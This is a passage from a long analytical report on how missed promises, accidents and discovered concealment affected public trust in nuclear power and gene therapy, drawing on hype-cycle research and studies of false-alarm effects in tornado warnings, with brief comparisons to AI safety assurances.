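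Experts had often described a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. Rasmussen estimated that it was about fifty times more likely, and that the main causes were small leaks, human error and shared failures rather than the large pipe breaks that regulators had prepared for. The study thus contained a warning as well as an assurance, but the NRC publicised the assurance, saying in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

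### The Lewis review and the withdrawn endorsement

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing the NRC, wrote to the agency with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. The NRC appointed a review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included both critics and defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and an important advance. The group could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, because the study had erred in both directions. For example, it had handled shared failures badly, but had also ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency.

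The reviewers were certain, however, that the study had understated its uncertainty. Its summary said the true probabilities might be five times higher or lower than the estimates. The reviewers thought the range should be much wider but could not say by how much. They also found that the team had ignored or evaded some cogent criticism of its draft, and that its calculations were so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check them.

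They particularly criticized the summary, the only part that most politicians and journalists read. Its graphs compared reactors with fires and plane crashes by counting only deaths soon after the accident. A later table estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should never have been attached to the study.

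On January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted these findings. In a policy statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall estimate of accident risk as reliable. It still supported the method and told its staff to use it wherever the data were good enough.

The regulator was admitting, against its own interest, that it had sounded more certain about reactor safety than it could justify. It had not found that reactors were dangerous, but that distinction was difficult to get across. A few days later, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* reported that the government had admitted some of its reassurance was "unfounded", and that opponents of nuclear power had gained a psychological boost.

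### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the withdrawal, on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut, misread the water level and reduced the emergency cooling. Water no longer covered much of the reactor's core, which overheated.

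Very little radiation escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) estimated that the radiation would cause 0.7 cancer deaths on average among the two million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. The main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

The investigators criticized attitudes much more harshly. After years in which no plant had visibly hurt a member of the public, the belief that plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators elsewhere had made the same mistake with the cooling and that next time it could be serious, but nobody passed new instructions to the operators. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) adds that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time and had not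 considered most of them important.

The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified small leaks and operator error as leading dangers, and Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The presidential commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident of this kind "should have been expected" by then, since American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years. The study's headline estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years implied only a 2% chance of a meltdown in that time, yet engineers who examined the reactor in the 1980s found that about half the core had melted. The accident gave outsiders good reason to doubt the estimate, although a single accident could not refute it.

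### What the accident did to opinion

The accident's clearest effect was on trust in Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls and found that consistent majorities accused the company of concealing the danger. The presidential commission judged the company less harshly. It found that the company had played down the accident on the first day, despite substantial evidence that it was serious, but found no systematic cover-up. Officials were often confused, and later that week the NRC put out exaggerated stories of danger.

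Americans' beliefs about nuclear safety changed little after the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, 64% told the pollster Harris that nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe. A week after the accident, 67% did. The share who said "very safe" fell by five points to 21%, and the share who said "not so safe" rose by two points to 30%. People could evidently think that a company had lied to them about an accident and still think reactors in general were fairly safe.

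Support for building more plants fell and then partly recovered. Before the accident, supporters led opponents by 26 points in Harris's polls. The lead shrank to one point shortly afterwards and grew back to 19 by August. Opponents moved ahead twice in October and November, around the time the presidential commission published its report, but by January 1980 supporters were 12 points in front again. The reactor had done no further harm by autumn, so the dip may reflect the report's account of how badly the company and the regulator had behaved. But polls this close together can also move for other reasons, and Resources found that changing the wording about safety could shift opposition by 40 points.

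Some of the loss of support came before the accident. In October 1978 Americans already opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, reversing earlier results. A poll soon after the accident found almost no change. Reactions also differed between countries. Resources' *The accident heard around the world* reports that opposition rose in Canada and Sweden, barely changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, even though 76% there called the accident serious or catastrophic.

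Over the following years, the public still accepted the technology more than it trusted the institutions behind it. In *Risk cognition and the public*, a survey study covering three years, most respondents expected another such accident in their lifetimes and thought that government and utilities were still losing public trust. Most also wanted existing plants to keep running, with better safeguards. Opposition to new plants grew in the early 1980s, but analysts disagree about the cause. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa said that much of the change tracked the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had little effect, but an article in Physics and Society (2001) credits Chernobyl with ending the public's ambivalence.

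Regulators and companies changed their practices faster than the public changed its mind about safety. The NRC began to apply the *Reactor Safety Study*'s insights and revised its policy so that environmental reviews would consider severe accidents it had previously dismissed as too unlikely. The industry set up its own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (Ebinger, *Three Strikes and Out?*, 2016).

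### Had costs already stopped the orders?

Orders for new American reactors had nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* gives 41 new orders in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects because money was short and they expected demand to grow more slowly, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. The timing of the orders is hard to reconcile with the common belief that the accident ended the growth of nuclear power in America. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) defend that belief in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, arguing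 that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the reactor fleet.

The collapse began in 1974, so the 1979 accident cannot have caused it, though the accident may well have ended projects that would otherwise have survived. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of the reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, and many of the plants cancelled later were already in financial difficulty.

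Cost and distrust also partly overlap as explanations. Time blamed the doubling of construction costs partly on inflation and partly on tighter regulation, and said that safety and environmental concerns had helped stretch the average building time from seven years to twelve. Some of that regulation came from people who no longer trusted the AEC. Still, utilities stopped ordering reactors because reactors had become a bad investment, and they would have had that reason even if everyone had believed the safety assurances.

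### Gene therapy before 1999

Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, usually carried by a modified virus called a vector. The first approved American trial began in 1990 with a four-year-old girl who had an inherited immune deficiency. She improved, but she was also taking a conventional drug, so her doctors could not tell how much the new genes had helped. Researchers and companies nevertheless predicted cures for cystic fibrosis and cancer.

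In 1995 Harold Varmus, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked a panel to review gene therapy. In December its chairmen, Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky, reported that none of the more than 100 approved trials had definitively shown a benefit to patients. They blamed "overselling" by researchers and their sponsors, including the government, for a widespread belief that the therapy was further along than it was, and warned that this could damage confidence in the field. They recommended more basic research, particularly on vectors.

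This finding that the field had missed its promises was about as authoritative as a field can receive. It didn't stop the trials or lead to a general inquiry into their safety.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs controlled it. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that was testing whether a vector was safe enough to try on babies with the fatal form. He could not expect any benefit himself. Doctors infused the vector into his liver on September 13, his immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

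His father, Paul Gelsinger, at first defended the researchers in public. He changed his mind in December, around the time of a public meeting where officials and scientists reviewed the trial's problems and he learned how little evidence there was that gene therapy worked in anyone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses trials, had found that earlier volunteers had serious liver reactions that should have paused the trial, and that the team failed to report them promptly. Jesse Gelsinger's ammonia level shortly before the infusion had been above the trial's limit. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar vector.

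James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had also founded a company, Genovo, that helped fund the institute and had rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university both held shares in Genovo. The university denied that these financial interests had affected the trial. It settled with the Gelsinger family in 2000 and with the Justice Department in 2005, without admitting wrongdoing.

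The reporting failures extended beyond Pennsylvania. When the NIH asked everyone using the same type of virus to send in their records, it received 691 reports of serious adverse events. Researchers had previously sent it only 39 of these as its rules required. Many of the events came from the patients' underlying illnesses, and some researchers had told the FDA, which kept such reports confidential. But the committee that was supposed to review risks in public had seen only a small fraction of the evidence.

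In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human trials at Wilson's institute. In March the two agencies announced closer monitoring of trials and regular meetings where researchers would share safety data, and they later opened a joint database of adverse events. The American Society of Gene Therapy told researchers with a financial stake in a trial's sponsor not to choose the patients or obtain their consent.

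### The leukaemia cases

Soon afterwards, gene therapy had its first clear success. In April 2000 a team in Paris led by Alain Fischer and Marina Cavazzana-Calvo reported that it had restored the immune systems of baby boys with a disorder that usually kills in infancy unless a bone-marrow transplant succeeds. In 2002 one of the boys developed leukaemia, and a second case followed within months. The vector had inserted itself near a gene that can cause cancer. Five of the 20 boys in the French trial and a similar British trial eventually developed leukaemia, and one died.

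The therapy had caused this harm and hurt more people than the Pennsylvania trial had. The French team told regulators and the public about the first case within weeks, stopped treating new patients and published its analysis of the cause, so nobody had to reconstruct what the researchers had known. In January 2003 the FDA suspended 27 American trials that used similar vectors. The next month its advisers recommended letting treatment continue for children with this disorder who had no better option.

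Scientists then designed safer vectors. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, and the FDA approved its first for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, in 2017. Safer vectors probably contributed more to the field's recovery than better reporting did, though researchers learned from the reports of leukaemia what they had to fix.

Stricter rules did not end concealment. In 2019 the FDA disclosed that AveXis, a Novartis company, knew about manipulated animal data before the agency approved its gene therapy for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, but told the agency only after approval. The FDA criticised the company but left the treatment on the market because the results in patients did not depend on those data.

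### Missed promises, harm and concealment

Missed promises alone did surprisingly little damage in either field. Strauss's forecast embarrassed the nuclear industry but didn't hurt its early sales, and gene therapy kept most of its funding and trials after the 1995 review. Rising costs hurt nuclear power far more, but they drove buyers away without convincing them that reactors were unsafe.

Harm does not fit the pattern well either. The AEC lost its authority without a serious public accident, and Metropolitan Edison lost the public's trust after one that injured almost nobody. Paul Gelsinger forgave the researchers for his son's death until he learned what they had left out. In each case, people reacted to something they thought an institution had known and kept from them. The experiments by White and Eiser described earlier are consistent with this: the managers who lost the most trust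 were those who missed a real danger and then hid it.

The comparison between Gelsinger and the French boys is the most persuasive, but the cases differed in more than openness. The boys would probably have died without treatment, and most were cured, whereas Gelsinger was fairly healthy and stood to gain nothing. Parents and regulators might have tolerated the leukaemias even if the French team had been slower to report them.

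Harm and concealment are also hard to separate because harm tends to expose concealment. The NIH would not have searched for the missing reports if Gelsinger had not died. The 1973 release of the AEC's damage estimate helps separate the two because it was prompted by a threatened lawsuit rather than an accident.

Nuclear power and gene therapy are famous partly because things went wrong and investigators obtained the files. Comparing them leaves out organisations that hid a danger and never had an accident, whose reputations may be excellent. It also leaves out those that reported an accident promptly and kept everyone's trust, and any that did so and were ruined anyway. The two histories show that discovered concealment can destroy trust where missed promises and even deaths had not, as it did again for the self-driving car company Cruise in 2023. They do not show how often this happens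 or that disclosure is in a company's interest. A company deciding whether to disclose a problem must also weigh the chance that nobody will ever find out.

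## 1993 to 2026: what researchers found about hype and disappointment

In 1995 an official review concluded that no gene therapy trial had definitively helped patients, yet most of the field's trials went on. Sociologists explain such persistence by pointing out that by the time a promise fails, funders, companies and governments have often built plans around it, and they may carry on whether or not they still believe it. This explanation comes from the sociology of expectations, the study of how shared beliefs about a technology's future attract money, allies and rules in the present. Since the 1990s its researchers have examined fields from pig organ transplants to hydrogen cars. Their results cast doubt on the popular idea that every new technology goes through hype, collapse and recovery in that order.

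### How a promise becomes an obligation

In the Dutch doctoral thesis *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that statements about the future "protect and even demand activities" that shape a technology. Sociologists now call this process the promise-requirement cycle. It begins when scientists or companies make a broad promise, for instance that thin filters called membranes will separate industrial chemicals cheaply. Interested funders, customers and regulators ask for details, such as how pure the product will be, what it will cost and when it will be ready. The promoters' answers become requirements, and sponsors measure progress against them. Good results bring bigger promises and more support. After poor results, the promoters may postpone, narrow or drop the promise, and the cycle starts again with new targets. Sponsors often tolerate a gap between promise and performance.

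Van Lente studied this at three scales. At the chemical company AKZO, expectations about a research project set its agenda and protected it. In membrane technology, a community formed around something people thought might be possible one day. The largest case was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television, which van Lente used to illustrate Western culture's general faith in technology.

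Such a race can continue even when the participants doubt the forecast. A government that expects high-definition television to flop may still fund it if other governments are doing so, because being the only one to get it wrong would be worse than making the same mistake as everyone else. Continued spending is therefore weak evidence that funders still believe the forecast.

Some promises are too vague to commit anyone to act. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology, found that open-ended promises influenced policy debates but could hold back the products they described. In organic electronics and drug delivery, companies hesitated to invest because nobody had worked out what customers would want, so each waited for the others to act first. Vagueness also protects the speaker from missing a deadline. Anthropic's statement that AI could cure ancient diseases,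 for example, gives no date.

### What people do with the memory of a failed promise

In the early 1990s many transplant researchers expected to put pig organs into people within a few years. They had learned to add human genes to pigs, which they hoped would stop a patient's immune system from destroying the organ. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. For *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and a patients' representative after those hopes had faded.

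The interviewees gave similar accounts of early promise and later disappointment. A kidney surgeon blamed a prominent scientist for raising expectations too high, and admitted that he and many colleagues had not realised how long the work would take. A regulator recalled that the committee he sat on to judge the technology had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone had been thinking about whole organs and not about cells for treating the brain.

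They disagreed about whether stem cells, the new hope at the time, would also disappoint. The surgeon did not expect the same obstacles, since putting a pig's kidney into a human being was "an unnatural thing to do". A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh thought stem cells would run into the "same brick walls", because scientists who need money are under pressure to hype their work.

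The surgeon drew a lesson about pigs from the failure, while the Roslin researcher drew one about how scientists raise money. Only the second lesson applies to a new technology, which may help explain why AI could recover its reputation after two periods of disappointment. An investor who thought expert systems had failed because people had to write all the rules by hand had no reason to distrust a neural network that learned from data, but one who blamed AI researchers' tendency to exaggerate had good reason to.

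Brown and Michael suggest that people close to laboratory work tend to generalise from one disappointment to the next, while potential users are more likely to judge each technology separately. They call their evidence a small snapshot, and the interviewees were not neutral, because a researcher who predicts that stem cells will disappoint also makes it harder for rivals to raise money. The widespread pessimism about pig organs may also have been excessive, since in 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a genetically modified pig kidney into a living patient.

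### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, had already written a history of nuclear missile guidance when he published *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998). In it he proposes that uncertainty about a technology is high among the people closest to the making of knowledge about it, falls among those at a middle distance, and rises again among those furthest away. He draws this as a curve on a graph, with distance on the horizontal axis and uncertainty on the vertical. He calls it an oversimplification to assume, as seems natural, that the people who build a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it most.

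Uncertainty is high among the people doing the research, because they have seen experiments go wrong and know how many judgments go into a tidy result. It is lowest among people who use the results or run programmes that depend on them but see little of that work. It rises again among people who back a rival technology or object on moral, economic or political grounds.

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 partly fits this pattern. The officials who used it publicised its assurance but not its warning. But its engineers had also understated their uncertainty, despite working close to the calculations.

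*Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* compares two urban planning organisations that used the same AI simulation tool. The planning experts produced the simulations and showed them to people who could not check them. When the experts played up what the technology could do, their audience mistook the simulation for reality, and the experts lost authority. They kept their authority when they toned down the presentation, because the audience remembered that the results were uncertain. How deep the disappointment goes therefore depends partly on how the people who know a technology's weaknesses present its results.

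Someone buying a customer service chatbot for a company is in a similar position. The buyer sees a safety score and perhaps a demonstration, while the engineers who ran the tests know which attacks they left out and whether a slightly different question would have changed the score. If the buyer then assures customers that the chatbot is safe, the buyer may sound more certain than the engineers would. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is the kind of doubt MacKenzie's graph would lead us to expect from someone close to the work.

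Many people in AI's history do not fit this pattern. Arthur Samuel had built a learning program, yet he confidently dismissed Wiener's warning. It is also not always clear who is a maker and who is a user. For example, one company may train an AI model, another build a product on it, and a third adapt the product for a hospital. Myanna Lahsen found the same difficulty when she observed and interviewed the builders of large climate models and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. Several groups had made different parts of the models. She also found that the builders were sometimes less able than users to see where a model went wrong. This is a reason to let outsiders test an AI system even when its engineers are candid.

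Brown and Michael add that one person can be in two places on the graph. A scientist may be cautious in the laboratory and confident in front of investors without feeling any contradiction. They also think the dip narrows over time, as failures become known and fewer people remain certain. A listener deciding how much to trust an AI researcher's assurance therefore needs to know when the researcher gave it and to whom.

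### Gartner's curve

Most people in business know hype through the hype cycle, a curve that the American consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. Expectations of a new technology rise steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", climb a gentler "slope of enlightenment" and level off on a "plateau of productivity". Gartner tells clients that the curve can help them decide whether to invest early or wait for a sounder case. It can do so only if technologies usually follow the curve and someone can tell where a given technology is on it.

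Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies with its reports. They concluded that researchers might do better to look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how products spread. According to Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle*, an analysis of the curves published since 2000 showed that few technologies went through an identifiable cycle, and that Gartner had failed to identify most of the important technologies of the period early in their adoption.

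The Economist's own check in 2024, quoted in the same article, found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without a crash, and about six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered. So when Gartner put generative AI in the trough in 2025, nobody could infer from the curve alone that it would recover.

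*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found that the pattern of hype and disappointment differed a lot among three hyped technologies: internet phone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than older superconductors need. The study also found that how well a field coped with disappointment depended on how narrow and broad expectations affected each other.

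Another problem is that the curve's vertical axis sometimes means expectation and sometimes visibility, as Shi and Herniman (2023) observe in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*. These can move in opposite directions, as when a plane crash makes an aircraft more visible but lowers what people expect of it. Brown and Michael point to a circular argument in the wider idea that optimism comes first and obstacles follow. People take high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, and then explain the high hopes by its youth.

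### Disappointment without a failure

Some researchers have asked whether a cycle could arise even if the technology never disappointed. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 study, simulates a market in which expectations respond to performance, the media amplify expectations, and growing sales pay for further improvement. In the simulation, expectations overshoot, and adoption slows temporarily after performance disappoints, then recovers as the technology improves. The depth of the disappointment depends strongly on how much the media react, how slowly people adjust their expectations, and how fast the technology improves.

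A much simpler model shows why expectations overshoot. Suppose a new product's real performance is 100 from the day it goes on sale, and that the public starts out expecting nothing. Each month people use the product and close 30% of the gap between their expectations and its performance. The press also reports any rise or fall in expectations as news, which pushes expectations further in the same direction by 80% of the previous month's change. In symbols, with E for expectations:

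E next month = E now + 0.3 × (100 − E now) + 0.8 × (E now − E last month)

| Month | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations without the press | 30 | 66 | 83 | 94 | 97 | 99 |
| Expectations with the press | 30 | 119 | 157 | 100 | 70 | 94 |

Without press coverage, people gradually learn what the product can do, but with coverage their expectations rise far above the truth, fall well below it and then recover, even though the product never changes. Anyone who took the fall after the fifth month as proof that the developer had lied or that the technology had got worse would be wrong. Public disappointment is therefore less informative than a missed promise, which outsiders can check against a date or a result.

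The arithmetic shows only that such a cycle is possible. *Modeling Hype* also reports preliminary simulations, which have not yet been fitted to data from real industries. Few technologies seem to complete the cycle, and a realistic model would also have to explain why.

### What survives when expectations collapse

Around 2000, carmakers and governments had high hopes for hydrogen cars, in which fuel cells turn the gas into electricity. Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, describe how the excitement started a race to develop the technology and another to make the boldest claims about it. The disappointment that followed mostly affected areas where people had not turned their expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. For example, a ten-year research programme can outlast the enthusiasm that created it, while a company that has only put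 out press releases can quietly stop promoting the technology.

This finding does not prove that institutions protect a technology. Funders may have made long commitments to the projects that looked most likely to work, and those projects might have survived without the commitments.

Ruef and Markard studied fuel cells that supply buildings with heat and power. They explain how a technology survives after hype fades partly by separating three levels of expectation. Expectations about a single product or project can change quickly. Those about a whole field last longer, and ideas about the technology's place in society usually last longest. Even so, Ruef and Markard warn that fading hype can drive away money and people.

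In AI, the specific level would include the belief that a certain company will release a certain system next year. The belief that machines will eventually do most intellectual work is much broader. If AI follows the same pattern, a failed product should badly damage the first belief and hardly affect the second. Most warnings of catastrophe rest on the broad belief, so a disappointing product may reduce trust in them less than trust in its maker's sales forecast. The fuel-cell research did not examine belief in warnings, so it offers no direct evidence for this.

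### Is hype useful?

Some sociologists think new technologies need hype. Drivers will not buy hydrogen cars, for example, if there is nowhere to refuel, and energy companies will not build filling stations for cars that nobody drives. If enough people expect both to arrive, each side has a reason to start. Bakker and Budde credit hype with getting companies to stop waiting for each other, but they also warn that expectations can rise too high.

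Critics reply that hype misdirects money and talent, and that when it fades even careful researchers in the field suffer, as some did in the AI winters. In the 1980s newspapers and politicians talked constantly about industrial robots but paid little attention to programmable logic controllers, the plain boxes that switch factory machinery on and off, which arguably changed manufacturing more. The controllers evidently succeeded without much hype, but that does not show that every technology could. A factory could install a controller and benefit at once, whereas a hydrogen car is useless without a network of suppliers.

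Brown and Michael point out that an entrepreneur gains as soon as a promise lifts the share price, but investors, patients and governments usually bear the losses when it fails, and by then the entrepreneur may have moved on to another field. They conclude that the market puts few limits on exaggeration. A bad record also does little to restrain entrepreneurs who have left the field by the time it comes to light.

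Both sides could be right about the same episode, since hype may help start an industry and still ruin many of the people who believed in it. Researchers can rarely tell which effect is larger, because they would have to know what the money and effort would have achieved elsewhere.

### Hype as a profession

A group of scholars now proposes a field called Hype Studies, which would examine how people produce and use hype without assuming that it is either fraud or foresight. They argue that since the dot-com crash, hype has become a managed business with its own specialists.

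One of their examples is Juvo, a company founded in 2014 that used mobile phone records to help people without bank accounts obtain financial services. It claimed it could add $250 billion to the world economy. Industry analysts, the consultants whose ratings guide corporate buyers, did not know how to classify it. Juvo hired experts in analyst relations, who helped it relabel the product "Financial Identity as a Service". The analysts accepted this as a new category, Forbes wrote about it, and Mastercard helped build the market.

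If investors expect every founder to promise a revolution, even careful founders have to promise one. Listeners then learn little about a founder from the promise, and they learn less from a broken promise than they would if only reckless founders made such promises. In the earlier numerical example, one missed promise cut a listener's confidence that a developer was careful from 70% to about 30%. If competition forced careful developers to promise so much that they missed 60% of the time instead of 15%, the same miss would lower that confidence only to about 64%. This may be one reason missed promises so often go unpunished. It also makes broken promises a poor guide to whose safety assurances deserve belief.

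The claim that professionals now manage hype rests largely on long fieldwork among industry analysts and the people companies hire to influence them. Those people earn their living from the idea that expectations can be managed, and they deal mainly with technology for businesses. AI companies also speak directly to the public, without going through analysts.

### What the research leaves out

According to Shi and Herniman, most academic work on hype cycles tries to confirm that they exist by counting patents, news stories or internet searches. These counts measure how much attention a technology gets, and sometimes how much effort goes into it, but not what people believe about it. For example, a news story that calls an AI system dangerous counts the same as one that calls it harmless.

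A few studies look at what people said. Shi and Herniman describe one that sorted several thousand statements and events about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype in all three fuels it covered. But public statements show what speakers wanted others to believe, which may differ from what listeners believed.

Safety language raises the same difficulty. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that AI researchers and companies benefit from words with both an everyday and a technical meaning. To most people, an "aligned" AI system sounds like one that shares human values, but developers may mean that they trained it to produce answers people rated highly, which is a much smaller achievement. If critics object, a developer can fall back on the technical meaning. LaCroix and colleagues make a good case that the word invites misunderstanding,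 but their analysis is philosophical and does not measure how many people misunderstand it or whether they trust a system more as a result.

To learn how disappointment affects belief in safety claims, researchers would need to question the same people before and after a promise failed, as Eiser did with attitudes to nuclear power around the time of the Chernobyl disaster. None of the hype studies described here did this. Brown and Michael came close by studying transplants of pig organs, which could have passed an animal disease to the patient. But the interviews they quote are about whether the transplants would ever work, so we can't tell from them whether people who had lost faith in the technology also stopped worrying about the disease.

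## 1984 to 2026: do warnings lose their force when no disaster follows?

Hype researchers have barely studied belief in warnings, but disaster researchers have studied for forty years whether people respond less to warnings when no disaster followed earlier ones. They call this the false-alarm effect, or the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. Most of the evidence concerns weather warnings, and it is mixed.

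### Fear in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported the first large set of experiments on this question in 1984. He told volunteers they would receive a strong electric shock at a set time, and they watched a clock as that time approached. He cancelled the shock and later threatened them again. He measured heart rate and skin conductivity as signs of fear. The volunteers were less afraid the second time. Their fear fell further if the first shock had seemed very likely, or if the second threat closely resembled the first. Telling them why he had cancelled the shock did not restore his credibility.

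Breznitz treated it as an open question whether people who feel less fear also do less to protect themselves. In some experiments, volunteers could take protective action during three minutes of staged warnings, and most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. He thought this timing might explain how fear and protective behaviour were related, and designed another experiment to separate the two.

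*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured responses instead of fear. In the experiment, 138 students worked on a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Students tended to match their response rate to the share of genuine alarms. A person who answers a random quarter of the alarms will, on average, miss three-quarters of the real emergencies.

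### Tornado warnings

American tornado warnings are a good place to look for the effect outside the laboratory, because about three in four are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. An area's false-alarm ratio is the share of its warnings that are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had ignored warnings, but did not observe whether anyone did.

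For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households between 2008 and 2010, within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, and asked what people had done in response. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. They estimated that a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of taking any action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

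Yet these people did not seem to know that their warnings were often false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that the actual ratio did not predict people's ratings, and that the ratings did not predict who took action. If false alarms changed behaviour, they did so without people knowing how frequent they were. Residents may have learned from neighbours, or from repeated uneventful warnings, that a siren seldom meant danger.

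The result is less certain than a sample of 804 suggests. Everyone in a county shared the same ratio, so the study was in effect comparing 17 counties, whose storms also differed in severity. Trainor and colleagues interviewed only 11% of the households they tried to reach, and they urged significant caution.

A larger survey found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 people across the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. Respondents estimated on average that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, when the true figure was about 87%. The actual local rate predicted neither their estimates nor whether they said they had acted on a past warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. Perhaps people who respond to more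 warnings also notice more false alarms.

People told the researchers that they felt much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and that their anger did not change. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen and follow directions next time, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. Some people presumably agreed with both statements. People's predictions about their own behavior are also weaker evidence than what they actually did, since few people like to describe themselves as reckless.

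### Why the results differ

The two surveys covered different places. Trainor and colleagues also asked about a storm within the past few weeks, whereas Lim and colleagues asked about warnings that could be much older. About 30% of Lim's respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. When nearly all warnings are false, counties may differ too little to reveal an effect.

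People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then weakened or went elsewhere. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them said the forecasters had lied. Someone in the first group can get ten false alarms and still think the forecasters did well each time.

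People find malfunctions harder to forgive. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state, an emergency siren repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded now, she would feel a rush of panic but wait to find out whether the alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". She was still afraid but no longer ready to leave right away, so measuring her fear alone would have missed the effect of the false alarms.

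The emotions that follow a false alarm may matter too. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. The actual false alarm ratio again did not predict what people believed it to be. But people who thought warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate, contrary to Lim's result. This tendency was weaker among those who felt positive emotions such as relief after false alarms.

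The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that being open can reduce scepticism. This fits White and Eiser's earlier experiment, in which an openly admitted false alarm raised trust a little, but it does not fit Breznitz's finding that an explanation made no difference. Breznitz was the only source of both the threat and the explanation, and his volunteers had no outside evidence that the danger had ever been real, unlike people who hear that a tornado passed five miles away.

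Overall, the field evidence makes a universal cry-wolf effect unlikely. A moderate effect is still possible, and it would be strongest where people think whoever raised the alarm had no good reason to.

### Does stating a probability help?

A forecaster can reduce false alarms by warning only when the danger is more likely, but will then miss more real events. American tornado forecasters seem to have made this trade-off. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that their skill had not changed in recent years but they were using a higher threshold for warnings. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. The alternative is to keep the threshold and tell people how likely the event is.

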